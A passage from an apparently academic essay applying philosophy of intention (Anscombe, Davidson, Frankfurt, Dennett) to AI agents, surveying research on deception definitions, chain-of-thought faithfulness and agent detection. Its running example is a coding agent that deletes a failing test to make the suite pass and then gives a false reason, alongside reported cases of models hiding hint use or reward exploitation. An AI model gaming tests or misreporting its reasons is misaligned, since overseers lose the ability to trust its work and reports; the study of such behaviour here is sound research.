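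In another test, the prompt told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". GPT-4 hinted at a yellow fruit when asked about breakfast. It stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana, but continued if the user had mentioned an apple.

A third test went wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make C-4. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have told the model what the instructions were for, or may have changed how it weighed being helpful against being harmless. In either case, the sentence did more than guarantee that the user would know how to make C-4.

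Two later papers bear on this difficulty. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a model's beliefs depend heavily on context, and that a model may respond to a description of a situation as if it were an instruction to play a role. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) notes that a language-model agent's actions are often only implicit in its text, which makes it hard to tell when an action has changed.

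The tests on GPT-4 also show only individual exchanges, whereas *Would this change your answer?* (2026) measures the effect of each edit over 30 responses. In one case, a model invented a file name because its instructions said to reply with "NO other text". Without that rule, it reported that the file was missing. This experiment identifies a cause of the behaviour, but not an outcome that the model was trying to bring about.

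*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) built benchmarks on Ward and colleagues' definition and concluded that language models can show consistent intentions. More recent experiments support a narrower claim. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) tested two families of models in a guessing game and a stock-trading task. He found that deceptive-looking behaviour can arise without a deceptive mechanism, but also that changing what the recipient knows can change a model's preference for deceiving. He adds that even a deceptive mechanism would not establish that the model is an agent in the deception.

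### Davidson's and Anscombe's requirements

The causal definitions formalise the intention with which someone acts, which Davidson first explained by a primary reason. The utility function corresponds to the pro attitude in a primary reason, and the agent's causal model to the belief. The definitions leave out Davidson's requirement that the agent act because of that reason. In the earlier example, Larry wants a haircut and a bottle of cream soda, and goes to the barbershop for the haircut. If the haircut adds 10 to his utility, the soda adds 5 and the trip subtracts 2, going is worth 13. Staying at home would be worth 10 if he were guaranteed the haircut anyway, 5 if he were guaranteed the soda, and 15 if he were guaranteed both. Only guaranteeing both would make staying at home better than going, so by either definition Larry intends to get both. The utility function can represent a desire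 that he has but doesn't act on only by setting its value to 0, as if he didn't have it.

The definitions better capture Anscombe's requirement that an action be intentional under some description. The same deletion can be described as passing the test suite or as shipping the bug, and the definitions allow the agent to intend it under the first description but not the second. But they don't require the agent to know what it is doing or to be able to answer Anscombe's question "Why?".

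Anscombe also influenced a recent successor. Compagno and Zennaro (2026), in *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions*, draw on her to argue that it is a mistake to treat an intention as one more causal variable. They represent intention by a relation between two copies of a causal model, one showing what would have happened without the agent and the other showing what happened after it acted. Their operator,

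$$do^{\star}(X^{\star} = f(y))$$

sets the action $X^{\star}$ according to the value $y$ that the goal variable would otherwise have had. Someone who turns on a heater does so because the room would otherwise be cold.

To discover an intention, Compagno and Zennaro would intervene on the effects of an action. Smoking causes both pleasure and tar in the lungs. If removing the pleasure makes people stop smoking but removing the tar does not, they smoke for pleasure. This approach needs no utilities and doesn't assume that agents choose well, but it does assume that the agent knows the true causal structure and that its surroundings stay roughly constant while it acts. Compagno and Zennaro have tested it only in simulations. A thermostat also sets the heater according to how cold the room would otherwise be, so their operator has the same difficulty with thermostats as the behavioural definition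 does.

### Deviant causes

Davidson's climber is a hard case for any test of this kind. His grip loosens because the thought of letting go unnerves him. If he had been certain of losing the weight on the rope anyway, he would not have had the thought and his grip would have held. The same is true of a climber who lets go on purpose, so this counterfactual does not distinguish the two.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner handle the climber with a separate definition of intending an action, which requires that the agent had at least two actions to choose from and that no alternative had higher expected utility. In their view, the climber had no alternative at the moment he let go, so he didn't intend to let go. This gives the right answer, but only because the modeller has already decided that he had lost control. The definition doesn't explain what it is to lose control, which was Davidson's problem.

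They and Ward and colleagues also discuss a driver, again called Louis, who is on his way to kill his uncle. He gets so agitated that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. On both accounts Louis did not intend this, but only because he didn't know who the pedestrian was. If he had recognised his uncle a moment before he lost control, hitting him would have had the highest expected utility, and we would again have to stipulate that he had no alternative.

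The faulty clean-up script, which deleted the test because the agent's reasoning filled the disk, raises the same problem for behavioural tests. If the suite had been sure to pass, the agent wouldn't have written so much, the disk wouldn't have filled up and the test would have survived. Whether the test survives therefore depends on whether the suite is sure to pass, just as it would if the agent had requested the deletion. An engineer can exclude the case by counting only requests as actions, but she has to make that choice before applying the definition.

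### Outcomes that are hard to separate

In the "loop" version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where hitting one man will stop it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find that whether the person who pulls the lever intends the man's death depends on the model's variables. If the model has separate variables for the trolley hitting the man and for his death, she intends the hit but not the death. If one variable covers both, she intends the death. They think the second model is appropriate if she can't imagine the hit without the death.

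The coding agent's deletion removed both a failing test and the programmer's only warning. If a causal model represents these effects with separate variables, the agent intends only the removal of the test, because losing the warning would not by itself make the suite pass. If the model instead has a single variable for "the failing check is gone", the agent also intends the loss of the warning, even though its behaviour is the same.

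The choice of variables can even cause the definition to miss a motive. Suppose another agent gains 3 if the suite passes and 5 if the bug ships, and loses 1 by deleting the test. Deletion is again worth 7. If the suite were guaranteed to pass, the bug would ship too, and leaving the test would be worth 8. If only the bug were guaranteed to ship, leaving the test would be worth 5. The minimal set is therefore the pass alone, so on this definition the agent does not intend to ship the bug, although most of its gain comes from shipping it.

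Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a case with the same structure, in which a student studies both for good grades and for the job they will bring. They fix the model by adding a variable for her sense of accomplishment, so that the value of the grades no longer depends on the variable that leads to the job. This works, but a modeller has to know about both motives to see that the extra variable is needed. Ward and colleagues' minimality condition gives the same result in the original model.

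Some pairs of outcomes can't be separated by any intervention. For example, nobody can make every test pass without also ensuring that no test fails. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) develops a logic in which an agent can intend one of two equivalent outcomes without intending the other, depending on the decision it faces. A causal model has no comparable way to distinguish equivalent outcomes.

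### When the utilities are guesses

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that agents don't have complete probability and utility functions. Someone who infers an agent's utilities from its behaviour has to assume that it chose well by its own standards, and many sets of utilities will fit the same choice. For example, a saboteur that gains 8 from a shipped bug, gains nothing from passing tests and loses 1 by deleting a test will also get 7 for deleting the test and 0 for leaving it alone.

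Guaranteeing the bug's release would distinguish the saboteur from the original agent. The original agent would still delete the test to get its pass, while the saboteur would have nothing left to gain by deleting it. Guaranteeing the pass would not distinguish them, because both would stop deleting the test. Choosing a useful intervention therefore requires some idea of which motives to compare.

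The method also assumes that the agent adapts when its reasons change. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) edited factors such as the cost of an option or the severity of a harm. When a model's rationale appealed to expected value, its decision changed in the predicted direction in 59% of cases for o3, 88% for Opus 4.8, and somewhere in between for two other models. The samples are too small to rank the models. But if an agent can fail to adapt in this way, one that keeps deleting tests after the pass is secure may still have intended the pass.

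The C-4 problem would also arise in an experiment on the coding agent, because an LLM agent learns of any change in its situation through its input. A message that the suite will pass whatever the agent does might also suggest that the programmer is watching, or that the tests don't matter. Researchers could compare it with messages that mention the tests just as prominently but don't guarantee a pass, and repeat each version many times in different words. If only the messages that guaranteed a pass stopped the deletions, the agent's interest in passing would explain this better than its sensitivity to wording.

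## Knowing what one is doing and endorsing one's motives

Anscombe would say that the causal definitions leave out the most important thing about acting intentionally, which is that the agent knows what it is doing. Other philosophers think that people also side with some of their motives and disown others, which computer scientists' definitions rarely mention. These are separate requirements, since a smoker can know that she is lighting a cigarette while wishing she didn't want one.

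### The pump and the shopping list

Anscombe's best-known example is a man who is moving his arm up and down. If we keep asking him why, he says that he is working a pump, then that he is pumping water into a house, then that he is poisoning the people inside, and finally that he is getting rid of the government they belong to. Millgram (2026), in *The Intention of Intention*, compares these descriptions to nested Russian dolls, because each answer places the same action in a wider context. The nesting stops where the man no longer has a working sense of how one thing brings about the next. He hopes that a utopia will follow, but he doesn't know how, so bringing it about isn't part of what he is doing.

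The question "Why?" still applies when the answer is "for no particular reason." It doesn't apply to anything a person is unaware of doing, such as alerting the burglar. The person must also know what they are doing without observing themselves. Someone watching a teacher write on a board has to look to find out what she is writing, but the teacher doesn't. Practical knowledge must involve more than this, though, because people also know the position of their limbs without looking.

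Anscombe uses a shopping list to show how practical knowledge differs from observational knowledge. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. Suppose both lists say "butter" but the man has bought margarine. The detective has made a mistake in his record and should correct it. The shopper's mistake is in what he did, and it would be absurd to fix it by changing "butter" to "margarine" on his list. Practical knowledge, like the shopper's list, sets the standard for the action, whereas the detective's knowledge has to match what happened.

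Philosophers dispute whether intentional action always requires such knowledge. Davidson described a man who presses hard on a page to make ten carbon copies and doubts that he is succeeding. Davidson thought that if the man is in fact making ten copies, he is doing so intentionally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of Anscombe distinguish two cases in reply. If the man can check the copies and make more, he may know that he is making ten, since people can be doing something they haven't yet finished. If he has only one attempt, success would be too much of an accident to be intentional.

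John Schwenkler's example is harder for them. A man is filling one of several cisterns and knows that some are broken, but not which. The one he is filling is sound, and he is filling it on purpose, but he can say only that he thinks he is filling it. Davidson required only that an agent know what he is doing under at least one of the descriptions under which he does it intentionally. This seems a fairer standard for software too.

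### Asking the coding agent why

Suppose the programmer notices that her project now has thirty-nine tests and asks the coding agent, "Why did you delete the test?" The agent replies that the test was out of date. The model produces this reply from the accumulated text, which already contains the request to delete the test and the sentence calling it out of date. A different model, which would clearly be in the detective's position, could read the same text and give the same answer.

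The moment of the deletion is a better place to look for practical knowledge. If the agent writes "I will now delete the test" and then requests the deletion, the sentence can't be a record of the deletion, which hasn't happened yet. The sentence also helps cause the deletion, since the model's next output depends on the text so far. But a thought can make itself true without being knowledge. For example, someone who trips partly because she thinks she will didn't know that she would trip.

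To distinguish an intention from such a thought, Velleman argues that people have a deep desire to understand themselves, so the thought "I will go to the shop" gives them a motive to go, and therefore a reason to believe that they will. A language model has a loose counterpart to this motive, because it learned from human text, in which people often do what they announce. One objection to Velleman is that a person who only wanted an accurate picture of herself could give up the belief instead of going to the shop. Similarly, the model could keep its text coherent either by doing what it announced or by writing that it has changed its mind.

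An engineer could base an experiment on the shopping list example. Suppose the agent announces that it will repair the date-handling code and leave the tests alone, and she secretly alters its next command to remove a test as well. When the agent finds out, it should restore the test if it treats its announcement as a standard, but just correct its summary if it treats the announcement only as a record. Restoring the test could also come from a trained habit of protecting tests, so she would have to repeat the experiment with announcements of actions that training doesn't favour.

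Even a clear result would not settle how people know what they are doing. Sarah Paul argues that we infer it from our knowledge of our intentions, so quickly that we don't notice the inference. Peter Carruthers goes further and holds that we know our own actions the same way we know other people's, only with much more evidence. If Carruthers is right, an agent that reads its own log is more like us than it seems. Anscombe's followers object that such an account makes us spectators of our own actions.

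Zhang and Varshney, in *Conceptualizing Agency*, hold that an AI system's explanations only simulate the giving of reasons. They say that people learn to give reasons in communities of conscious beings, in which AI systems cannot take part. But they assert without argument that the systems lack consciousness, so they don't fully support their conclusion. They are more convincing about users. A man who has an AI tool shade part of his drawing may be unable to explain the shading, whereas a sailor who doesn't know why he is hauling a rope can at least refer us to the captain, who does know. If the coding agent is only a tool and the programmer deleted her own test with it, she didn't know she was deleting the test. Whether she could refer us to the agent for the reason depends on whether we can trust its answers.

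### Hints that change the answer

Experiments on this question mostly use reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) planted hints in multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged the hint. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Chen and colleagues found acknowledgement rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. When reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for reward, the models mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

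Young ran a similar experiment on 12 open-weight models. He asked each model 498 questions without a hint, then again with each of six hints, which all pointed to the same wrong answer. He counted a hint as influential if the model switched to that answer. One hint only reordered the options and rarely had any effect. The other five changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models.

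Young got these figures by asking another model, Claude Sonnet 4, whether the reasoning depended on the hint. He also used a second method, which searched for keywords and referred unclear cases to a panel of three models. The two methods often disagreed:

| What the hint said | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, by keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| You chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
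| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A tag in the question gives this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The difference for the professor is probably large because the keyword search accepts any mention of her. A chain of thought that mentions her opinion and then claims to reach the same answer independently would pass the keyword test but could fail the other. Young also found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly double Chen and colleagues' figure. He attributes this to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader standard of acknowledgement. These percentages therefore depend heavily on the experiment and aren't a fixed property of a model.

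The programmer will often see only the agent's reply, not its chain of thought. In a rougher keyword count, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. He suggests that models suppress what they have recognised. They may instead have left it out to be brief, since they were told to select exactly one answer and were not asked to explain it.

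### Incomplete reasons and idle ones

Leaving out a reason is different from giving a false one. A man who says he took the bus because it was raining hasn't misled anyone if he was also tired. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint experiments don't distinguish the two. When they substituted an ellipsis for chains of thought that didn't mention an influential hint, the answer changed in well over 20% of cases for some models and hints, so the text had played a part in producing the original answer.

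They also generated up to 128 responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ responses would mention the hint. For one small model, Gemma 3 4B, and a hint from a professor, this chance was close to 90% with 16 responses. But the measure is generous. If a model mentions the hint in only 10% of its responses, the chance of at least one mention in 16 is already

$$1 - 0.9^{16} \approx 0.81$$

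This shows that the model can mention the hint, which is some evidence that the other responses are incomplete. But someone with practical knowledge of why she is acting can normally tell us the first time we ask. For hints in tags or visual patterns, extra responses made little difference.

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026; first circulated in 2025) conclude that a chain of thought is not enough to explain a model's behaviour without further checks. Zaman and Srivastava call this view misleading when it rests mainly on hint experiments, but they also want researchers to check chains of thought by several methods.

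One such check is to remove the basis for a stated reason. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) had small models choose among candidates with short profiles and say what was missing from one they had rejected. One model rejected a film, saying that its profile didn't mention the director's death. The model chose that film when Rastogi added a sentence about the director's death, but not when he instead added an irrelevant sentence about Chilean football.

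The results were mixed. In a run with three models and four options, Rastogi compared the relevant and irrelevant sentences on the same questions. When only one of them moved the choice to the rejected candidate, it was the relevant one about 3.6 times as often as the irrelevant one. This difference was not statistically significant in a run with three other models, or when the original three had six options. In the six-option run, even an irrelevant sentence moved the choice more often when he added it to the profile the model had criticised than to one it hadn't mentioned. Part of the effect may therefore come from where the new text goes rather than what it says. About 32% of the specific complaints were false, because the profile already contained the fact said to be missing.

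### Reasons that help to predict

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ask whether a model's explanation helps someone else predict what it will do. They gave 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and collected an answer and an explanation. Other models then predicted how the first would answer a similar question, both with and without its explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

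$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If the predictors are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the score is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. Over 7,000 pairs of questions, the models scored between 11% and 37%. Their explanations also scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher than explanations by unrelated models that had given the same answer. This advantage is small but appeared in all five families of models tested. It suggests that a model's explanation contains information about how the model decides that an outsider can't get from the question and the answer.

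In 5% to 15% of cases, the explanation led every predictor to the wrong conclusion. GPT-5.2 was asked about a car that would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. With the sexes exchanged, it chose to swerve into the men. If the principle had determined the first choice, the model should have continued in the second case too. Mayne and colleagues collected one answer per question, so some such reversals could be random, but Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same pair.

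Researchers disagree about whether larger models explain themselves better. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models for edits that would change their answers, and found a correlation of 0.87 between size and success. Young found almost no relation between a model's size and whether it acknowledged hints. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations improved with size among some smaller models, but found no clear trend among the leading commercial ones.

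### What the experiments test

These experiments measure how well a model's account of itself matches the influences on its behaviour. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful if it mentions a change to the prompt exactly when that change altered the decision. A system could meet this standard perfectly by running itself twice, with and without the change, and mentioning the change if the decisions differed. It would then know why it had acted, but only by observing itself.

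A person can also fail this standard and still have practical knowledge. Suppose a diner orders soup because it is at the top of the menu, without realising that its position influenced her. She still knows that she is ordering soup in order to have something hot. Anscombe distinguishes reasons from mental causes, such as a sudden noise that makes someone jump, and the soup's position is more like the noise. A professor's opinion is different because a model could treat it as a reason for its answer, so leaving it out is more damaging.

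Mayne and colleagues found that models explain themselves better than others explain them, which they take to show privileged self-knowledge. This is the result most favourable to practical knowledge in models. Part of the advantage may come from a model's access to its own chain of thought, but the Gemma 3 models, which didn't produce one, had a small advantage too. Still, knowledge can be privileged without being practical, as with knowledge of where one's limbs are. On the other side, *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) reports that how a situation is framed can change what models say about their own states even when those states stay the same.

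The programmer could apply Rastogi's method to the deleted test by restoring the project and adding a note confirming that the test matches the current specification. If the agent then repaired the code or reported the failure, the reason it first gave, that the test was out of date, would have had some influence on the deletion. If it deleted the test anyway and gave a new excuse, the first reason probably had no influence. She would learn something about the agent's reasons either way, but only the experiment with the altered command would begin to show whether the agent knows what it is doing in Anscombe's sense.

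### Wanting to be moved by a desire

The second requirement comes from an article Harry Frankfurt published in 1971, seven years before his account of guidance. Frankfurt asked what distinguishes persons from other agents and answered that persons care about which desires move them. An addict may want a drug and also want this desire not to move him. The second is a second-order desire, because it is about another desire. Frankfurt says that someone identifies with a desire when she wants to have it and wants it to move her. Another addict might crave the drug just as much and have no attitude to his craving. He too gets the drug on purpose, but he lacks the kind of will that Frankfurt thinks makes someone a person.

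Gary Watson objected that a second-order desire is just one more desire. If the addict's craving conflicts with his wish to be free of it, we need to know why the wish represents him better than the craving does. Adding a third-order desire would raise the same question.

Velleman drew a more radical conclusion from Frankfurt's observation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued in 1992 that a person can apparently always disown the attitudes that cause her behaviour. If so, they can cause it without her taking part in it. The standard theory, which explains action by such attitudes, would then leave the agent out and describe defective actions at best. Velleman therefore looked for an attitude that could play the agent's role because a person can't disown it, and he proposed the desire to act in accordance with reasons. This is a clever choice because anyone who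 looks for a good reason to disown that desire is already acting on it.

Bratman agreed that the standard theory doesn't explain self-government but thought that no such attitude was necessary. He instead extended his theory of planning to include self-governing policies, which are commitments about which desires to treat as reasons. For example, Nora may sometimes want to outdo her sister but have a policy of giving that desire no weight in her decisions. In Bratman's view, her policy has the "authority to speak for" her because it helps keep her life coherent over time. It also determines what counts as a reason for her, and she can reconsider it.

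Alfred Mele defends the standard theory against Velleman. He argues that agents deliberate, decide and act, and no desire does any of these, so a desire can play the role of the agent only metaphorically. Mele also says that a person who acts on a desire she disowns still takes part in her action, though defectively. The standard theory explains what it is to act intentionally. Self-control, autonomy and wholeheartedness are excellent forms of agency, and explaining them is a further task.

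Mele seems right about this. The unwilling addict who walks across town to buy a drug acts intentionally, however much he regrets it. A coding agent could therefore delete a test intentionally without endorsing anything. But endorsement may determine whether a goal is the agent's own, as some philosophers would say of the baker's daughter.

### Training on written principles

Developers also assign goals to language models, in some cases by training them on written principles. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic introduced a method called constitutional AI. The model writes a response, criticises it using a principle from a list, and rewrites it. The developers then train the model on the rewritten responses. In a second stage, a model judges which of two responses better fits a principle, and these judgements provide the reward for reinforcement learning.

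This resembles endorsement in some respects. The model evaluates its first attempt by a general standard and revises it accordingly. If training succeeds, the standard continues to shape its behaviour across many conversations, somewhat as a policy shapes a person's decisions over the years. Bratman describes policies by what they do, so a defender could argue that it doesn't matter what they are made of. It also need not matter that other people supplied the principles, since an assigned goal can become one's own.

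But the criticism in training is usually about a response, not a motive. "This answer could help someone commit fraud" is a judgement about a text. A second-order desire would have to be about what moved the model to write the answer, such as a tendency to please the user. An editor can correct articles without any view about why their authors wrote them, and the model seems to be in a similar position with its own drafts.

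There may also be nothing in a trained model that endorses its motives. A model that has learned from its rewritten responses may produce better first drafts without consulting any principle. Its motives, if it has any, would have changed without the model endorsing some over others. People acquire good habits this way too, but they can usually reflect on a habit later and reject it. A model can write such a reflection when asked, but in the usual design the reflection doesn't alter its weights, so it lasts only as long as the text that contains it.

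A model's statements about its principles are also weak evidence, for the same reason its other explanations are. GPT-5.2 stated a principle about not taking active measures, then departed from it when the sexes were swapped. A policy that a model abandons so easily doesn't play the role Bratman gives to policies. Researchers could use Mayne and colleagues' method to test whether knowing a model's professed values helps people predict its choices when following those values means giving something up.

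Such a test would show whether the model has stable policies about what to do, but not whether it has any attitude to its own motives. To test for such an attitude, researchers could look at how it deals with a tendency that conflicts with its principles. Suppose the coding agent reads in its notes that it has often deleted tests after two failed repairs. Before starting a new task, and without being told to, it makes the test files read-only and writes that it must ask the programmer before unlocking them. An addict who gives his money to a friend before going out does much the same thing. The agent might still have learned this precaution from stories about such people, so researchers would have to check whether it takes similar precautions against tendencies that no story describes.

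## Telling agents from other systems by behaviour or by internal structure

Nearly all the experiments proposed so far for the coding agent involve changing its situation and recording what it does next. We judge people and animals in much the same way, since we seldom look inside them. But something can behave like an agent without being one, so some researchers prefer to examine the structure that produces the behaviour. Computer scientists have devised precise behavioural tests, but these give different results even for the thermostat.

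### Beliefs for a thermostat

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, John McCarthy (1979) argued that we can sometimes correctly ascribe beliefs, intentions and wants to a machine, if we do so conservatively, and that sometimes we can't express what we know about its state in any other way. He thought even a thermostat could have beliefs, but only three: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is all right.

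McCarthy preferred to take mental qualities one at a time and ask when it is useful to ascribe each to a machine. A definition of mind that required most human mental qualities would have excluded every machine of his time and ended the discussion. Ascribing these qualities is easiest with a thermostat, because we know how it works, but most useful with systems whose structure we hardly know. The coding agent is one of these systems. Nobody can predict its next command by reading its billions of weights, but the short description "it thinks the test is out of date" gives us some idea of what it will do.

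Dennett developed a similar idea into a general theory. He distinguishes three ways of predicting what a system will do, which Wong explains with the thermostat. On the physical stance, we predict its behaviour from the laws of physics and the state of the circuit. On the design stance, we assume the device will do what its makers built it to do. On the intentional stance, we predict its behaviour from the beliefs and desires we ascribe to it, without needing to know what it is made of or how it works.

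A useful fiction could also predict well, so one might ask whether the beliefs and desires are real. Dennett answers that the intentional stance picks out real patterns. He imagines a Martian scientist who can calculate the path of every particle but would still miss generalisations that are more compact than anything in its physics. Suppose Nora's train to York is cancelled and she takes a coach. Her body moves quite differently from how it would have moved on the way to the train, but "she wants to see her sister" applies in both cases.

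Some systems don't have such a pattern. Newton's laws directly predict the parabola that a falling stone follows. If we said instead that the stone wants to reach the ground, we would still have to explain why it follows that path. Dennett calls the thermostat the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance.

### Triangles with motives

People also tend to see agency where there is none. Wong cites as evidence a 1944 study in which the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of two triangles and a disc moving around a box. Most viewers described a story in which the shapes chased, bullied or rescued one another.

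Under Dennett's theory, the triangles were agents only if the intentional stance helps to predict them; a viewer's inclination to use it is not enough. Still, "the big triangle is angry" might predict the next few seconds of the film quite well, because Heider and Simmel had planned the movements. The pattern in the film was real, but it came from the people who made it. A behavioural test must therefore compare the intentional explanation with its rivals, and perhaps also identify whose goals it has detected.

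### Comparing agents with devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the choice of stance into a calculation. An observer records a system's trajectory, the sequence of its inputs and outputs, and works out how probable the outputs would be on each of two hypotheses. If the system is a device, it follows a rule that maps inputs to outputs. If it is an agent, it chooses outputs that promote some goal, with occasional mistakes. With equal prior probabilities, Bayes' rule gives:

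$$P(\text{agent}\mid y) = \frac{P(y\mid\text{agent})}{P(y\mid\text{agent}) + P(y\mid\text{device})}$$

Suppose the observed trajectory $y$ has a probability of 0.02 if the system is an agent and 0.005 if it is a device. If the two were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the system is an agent is now 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.005) = 0.8. Both likelihoods are small because any particular trajectory is improbable, but only their ratio affects the result.

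Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle in a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent hypothesis covered four goals, one per balloon. The device hypothesis covered every rule that sets the next move based on the last move and whatever is in front of the triangle. There are about 280 trillion such rules, even without random errors. The numbers below are negative logarithms of the likelihoods, so lower numbers are better, and a difference of 2.3 makes one hypothesis ten times as likely as the other.

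| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Followed the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Took 66 steps to the blue balloon instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

The slow trip to the blue balloon favours the agent hypothesis by about 98,000 to 1, compared with about 940 to 1 for the direct trip to the magenta balloon. The slow trip is stronger evidence because the blue balloon was hard to reach, and a simple rule would be unlikely to get there even by a wasteful route. The calculation classes the random walk as a device with a probability of 0.92, but it only compares the two hypotheses, and neither predicts the walk well.

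The result also depends on which kinds of agent the observer considers. One triangle headed for a balloon and then changed course for another balloon. When Orseau and colleagues assumed that an agent keeps the same goal, the device hypothesis scored 64.5 and the agent hypothesis 92.1, where the lower score wins. When they allowed agents to switch goals occasionally, the agent hypothesis won easily with a score of 30.3. They accept this dependence and call the probability subjective because it reflects the observer's background knowledge.

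On this account, the thermostat is a borderline case because "start heating below the set temperature" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple descriptions. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is a clearer case. Its policy network only reacts to the board, without looking ahead, but a mechanical description of it would consist mostly of a long list of weights, while "it wants to win" is very short.

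### Changing what actions do

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object in *Discovering Agents* that Orseau and colleagues consider only what a system actually does, and may therefore mistake an accident for a purpose. Their example is a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe perfectly. They add that some behaviour is too simple for the comparison. If a system makes a single choice between left and right, no goal can describe that choice more briefly than "left" does.

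Kenton and colleagues propose instead that agents are systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. The rock would stay as it is if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive.

In their main example, a mouse stands on the middle square of three and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability

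$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$$

and going left gets it with probability 0.3. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, the two figures change places, and a mouse that has learned of the change will go left. The experimenter can also leave the cheese alone and change the ice so that the mouse slips three times out of four. The mouse should again go left, this time in order to slip to the right.

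To record such experiments, Kenton and colleagues extend the structural causal models used to define intention. They give each variable a second variable, its mechanism, which determines how the first depends on its causes. The mechanism for the mouse's movement is its policy, which has arrows running to it from the mechanisms for the ice and the cheese. The experimenter can then find out which variable the mouse cares about for its own sake. If she makes the chance of cheese the same wherever the mouse ends up, changes to the ice stop affecting its policy, so the mouse cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.

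A household thermostat fails this test. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still turn the cooler on whenever the room was cold. Its designers would have built it differently for a cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about most reinforcement learning policies. The policy is frozen after training, so only the training process would have responded to a different environment.

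Butlin, by contrast, still counts the Atari player DQN as an agent after its developers switch off learning. He agrees with Kenton and colleagues that the goal-directedness comes from training, but they disagree about which thing to call the agent. Some frozen systems do pass the test, however. The delivery robot that plans with a model, for example, changes its route as soon as someone corrects its record of the kitchen.

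When a person and a robot share one utility function, the method identifies them as a single agent that makes all the decisions of both. It would therefore count a programmer and a coding agent that had exactly the same goals as one agent. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an error to correct in later work. They also acknowledge that their results depend on which variables the modeller includes. Abel and colleagues later generalised this frame-dependence.

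### A score for goal-directedness

A system can pursue a goal more or less consistently, and a yes-or-no test doesn't register this. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a score based on Dennett's idea. They measure how much better we can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a given utility function $U$ than by assuming that it acts at random. For a single decision $D$ with $n$ options, made after observing $S$, the score of a policy $\pi$ is:

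$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log \pi_{\beta}(D\mid S) - \log\tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. The model policy $\pi_\beta$ gives higher probability to options with higher expected utility, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the probability depends on utility. At $\beta = 0$ the policy chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows it comes closer to always choosing the best option. The score uses the $\beta$ that best predicts the system's behaviour, so an agent that often fails to choose the best option can still count as goal-directed.

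Suppose another mouse sees which side the cheese is on and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model gives that choice a probability of 0.8, and the average logarithm of its predictions is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing averages ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the same score, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

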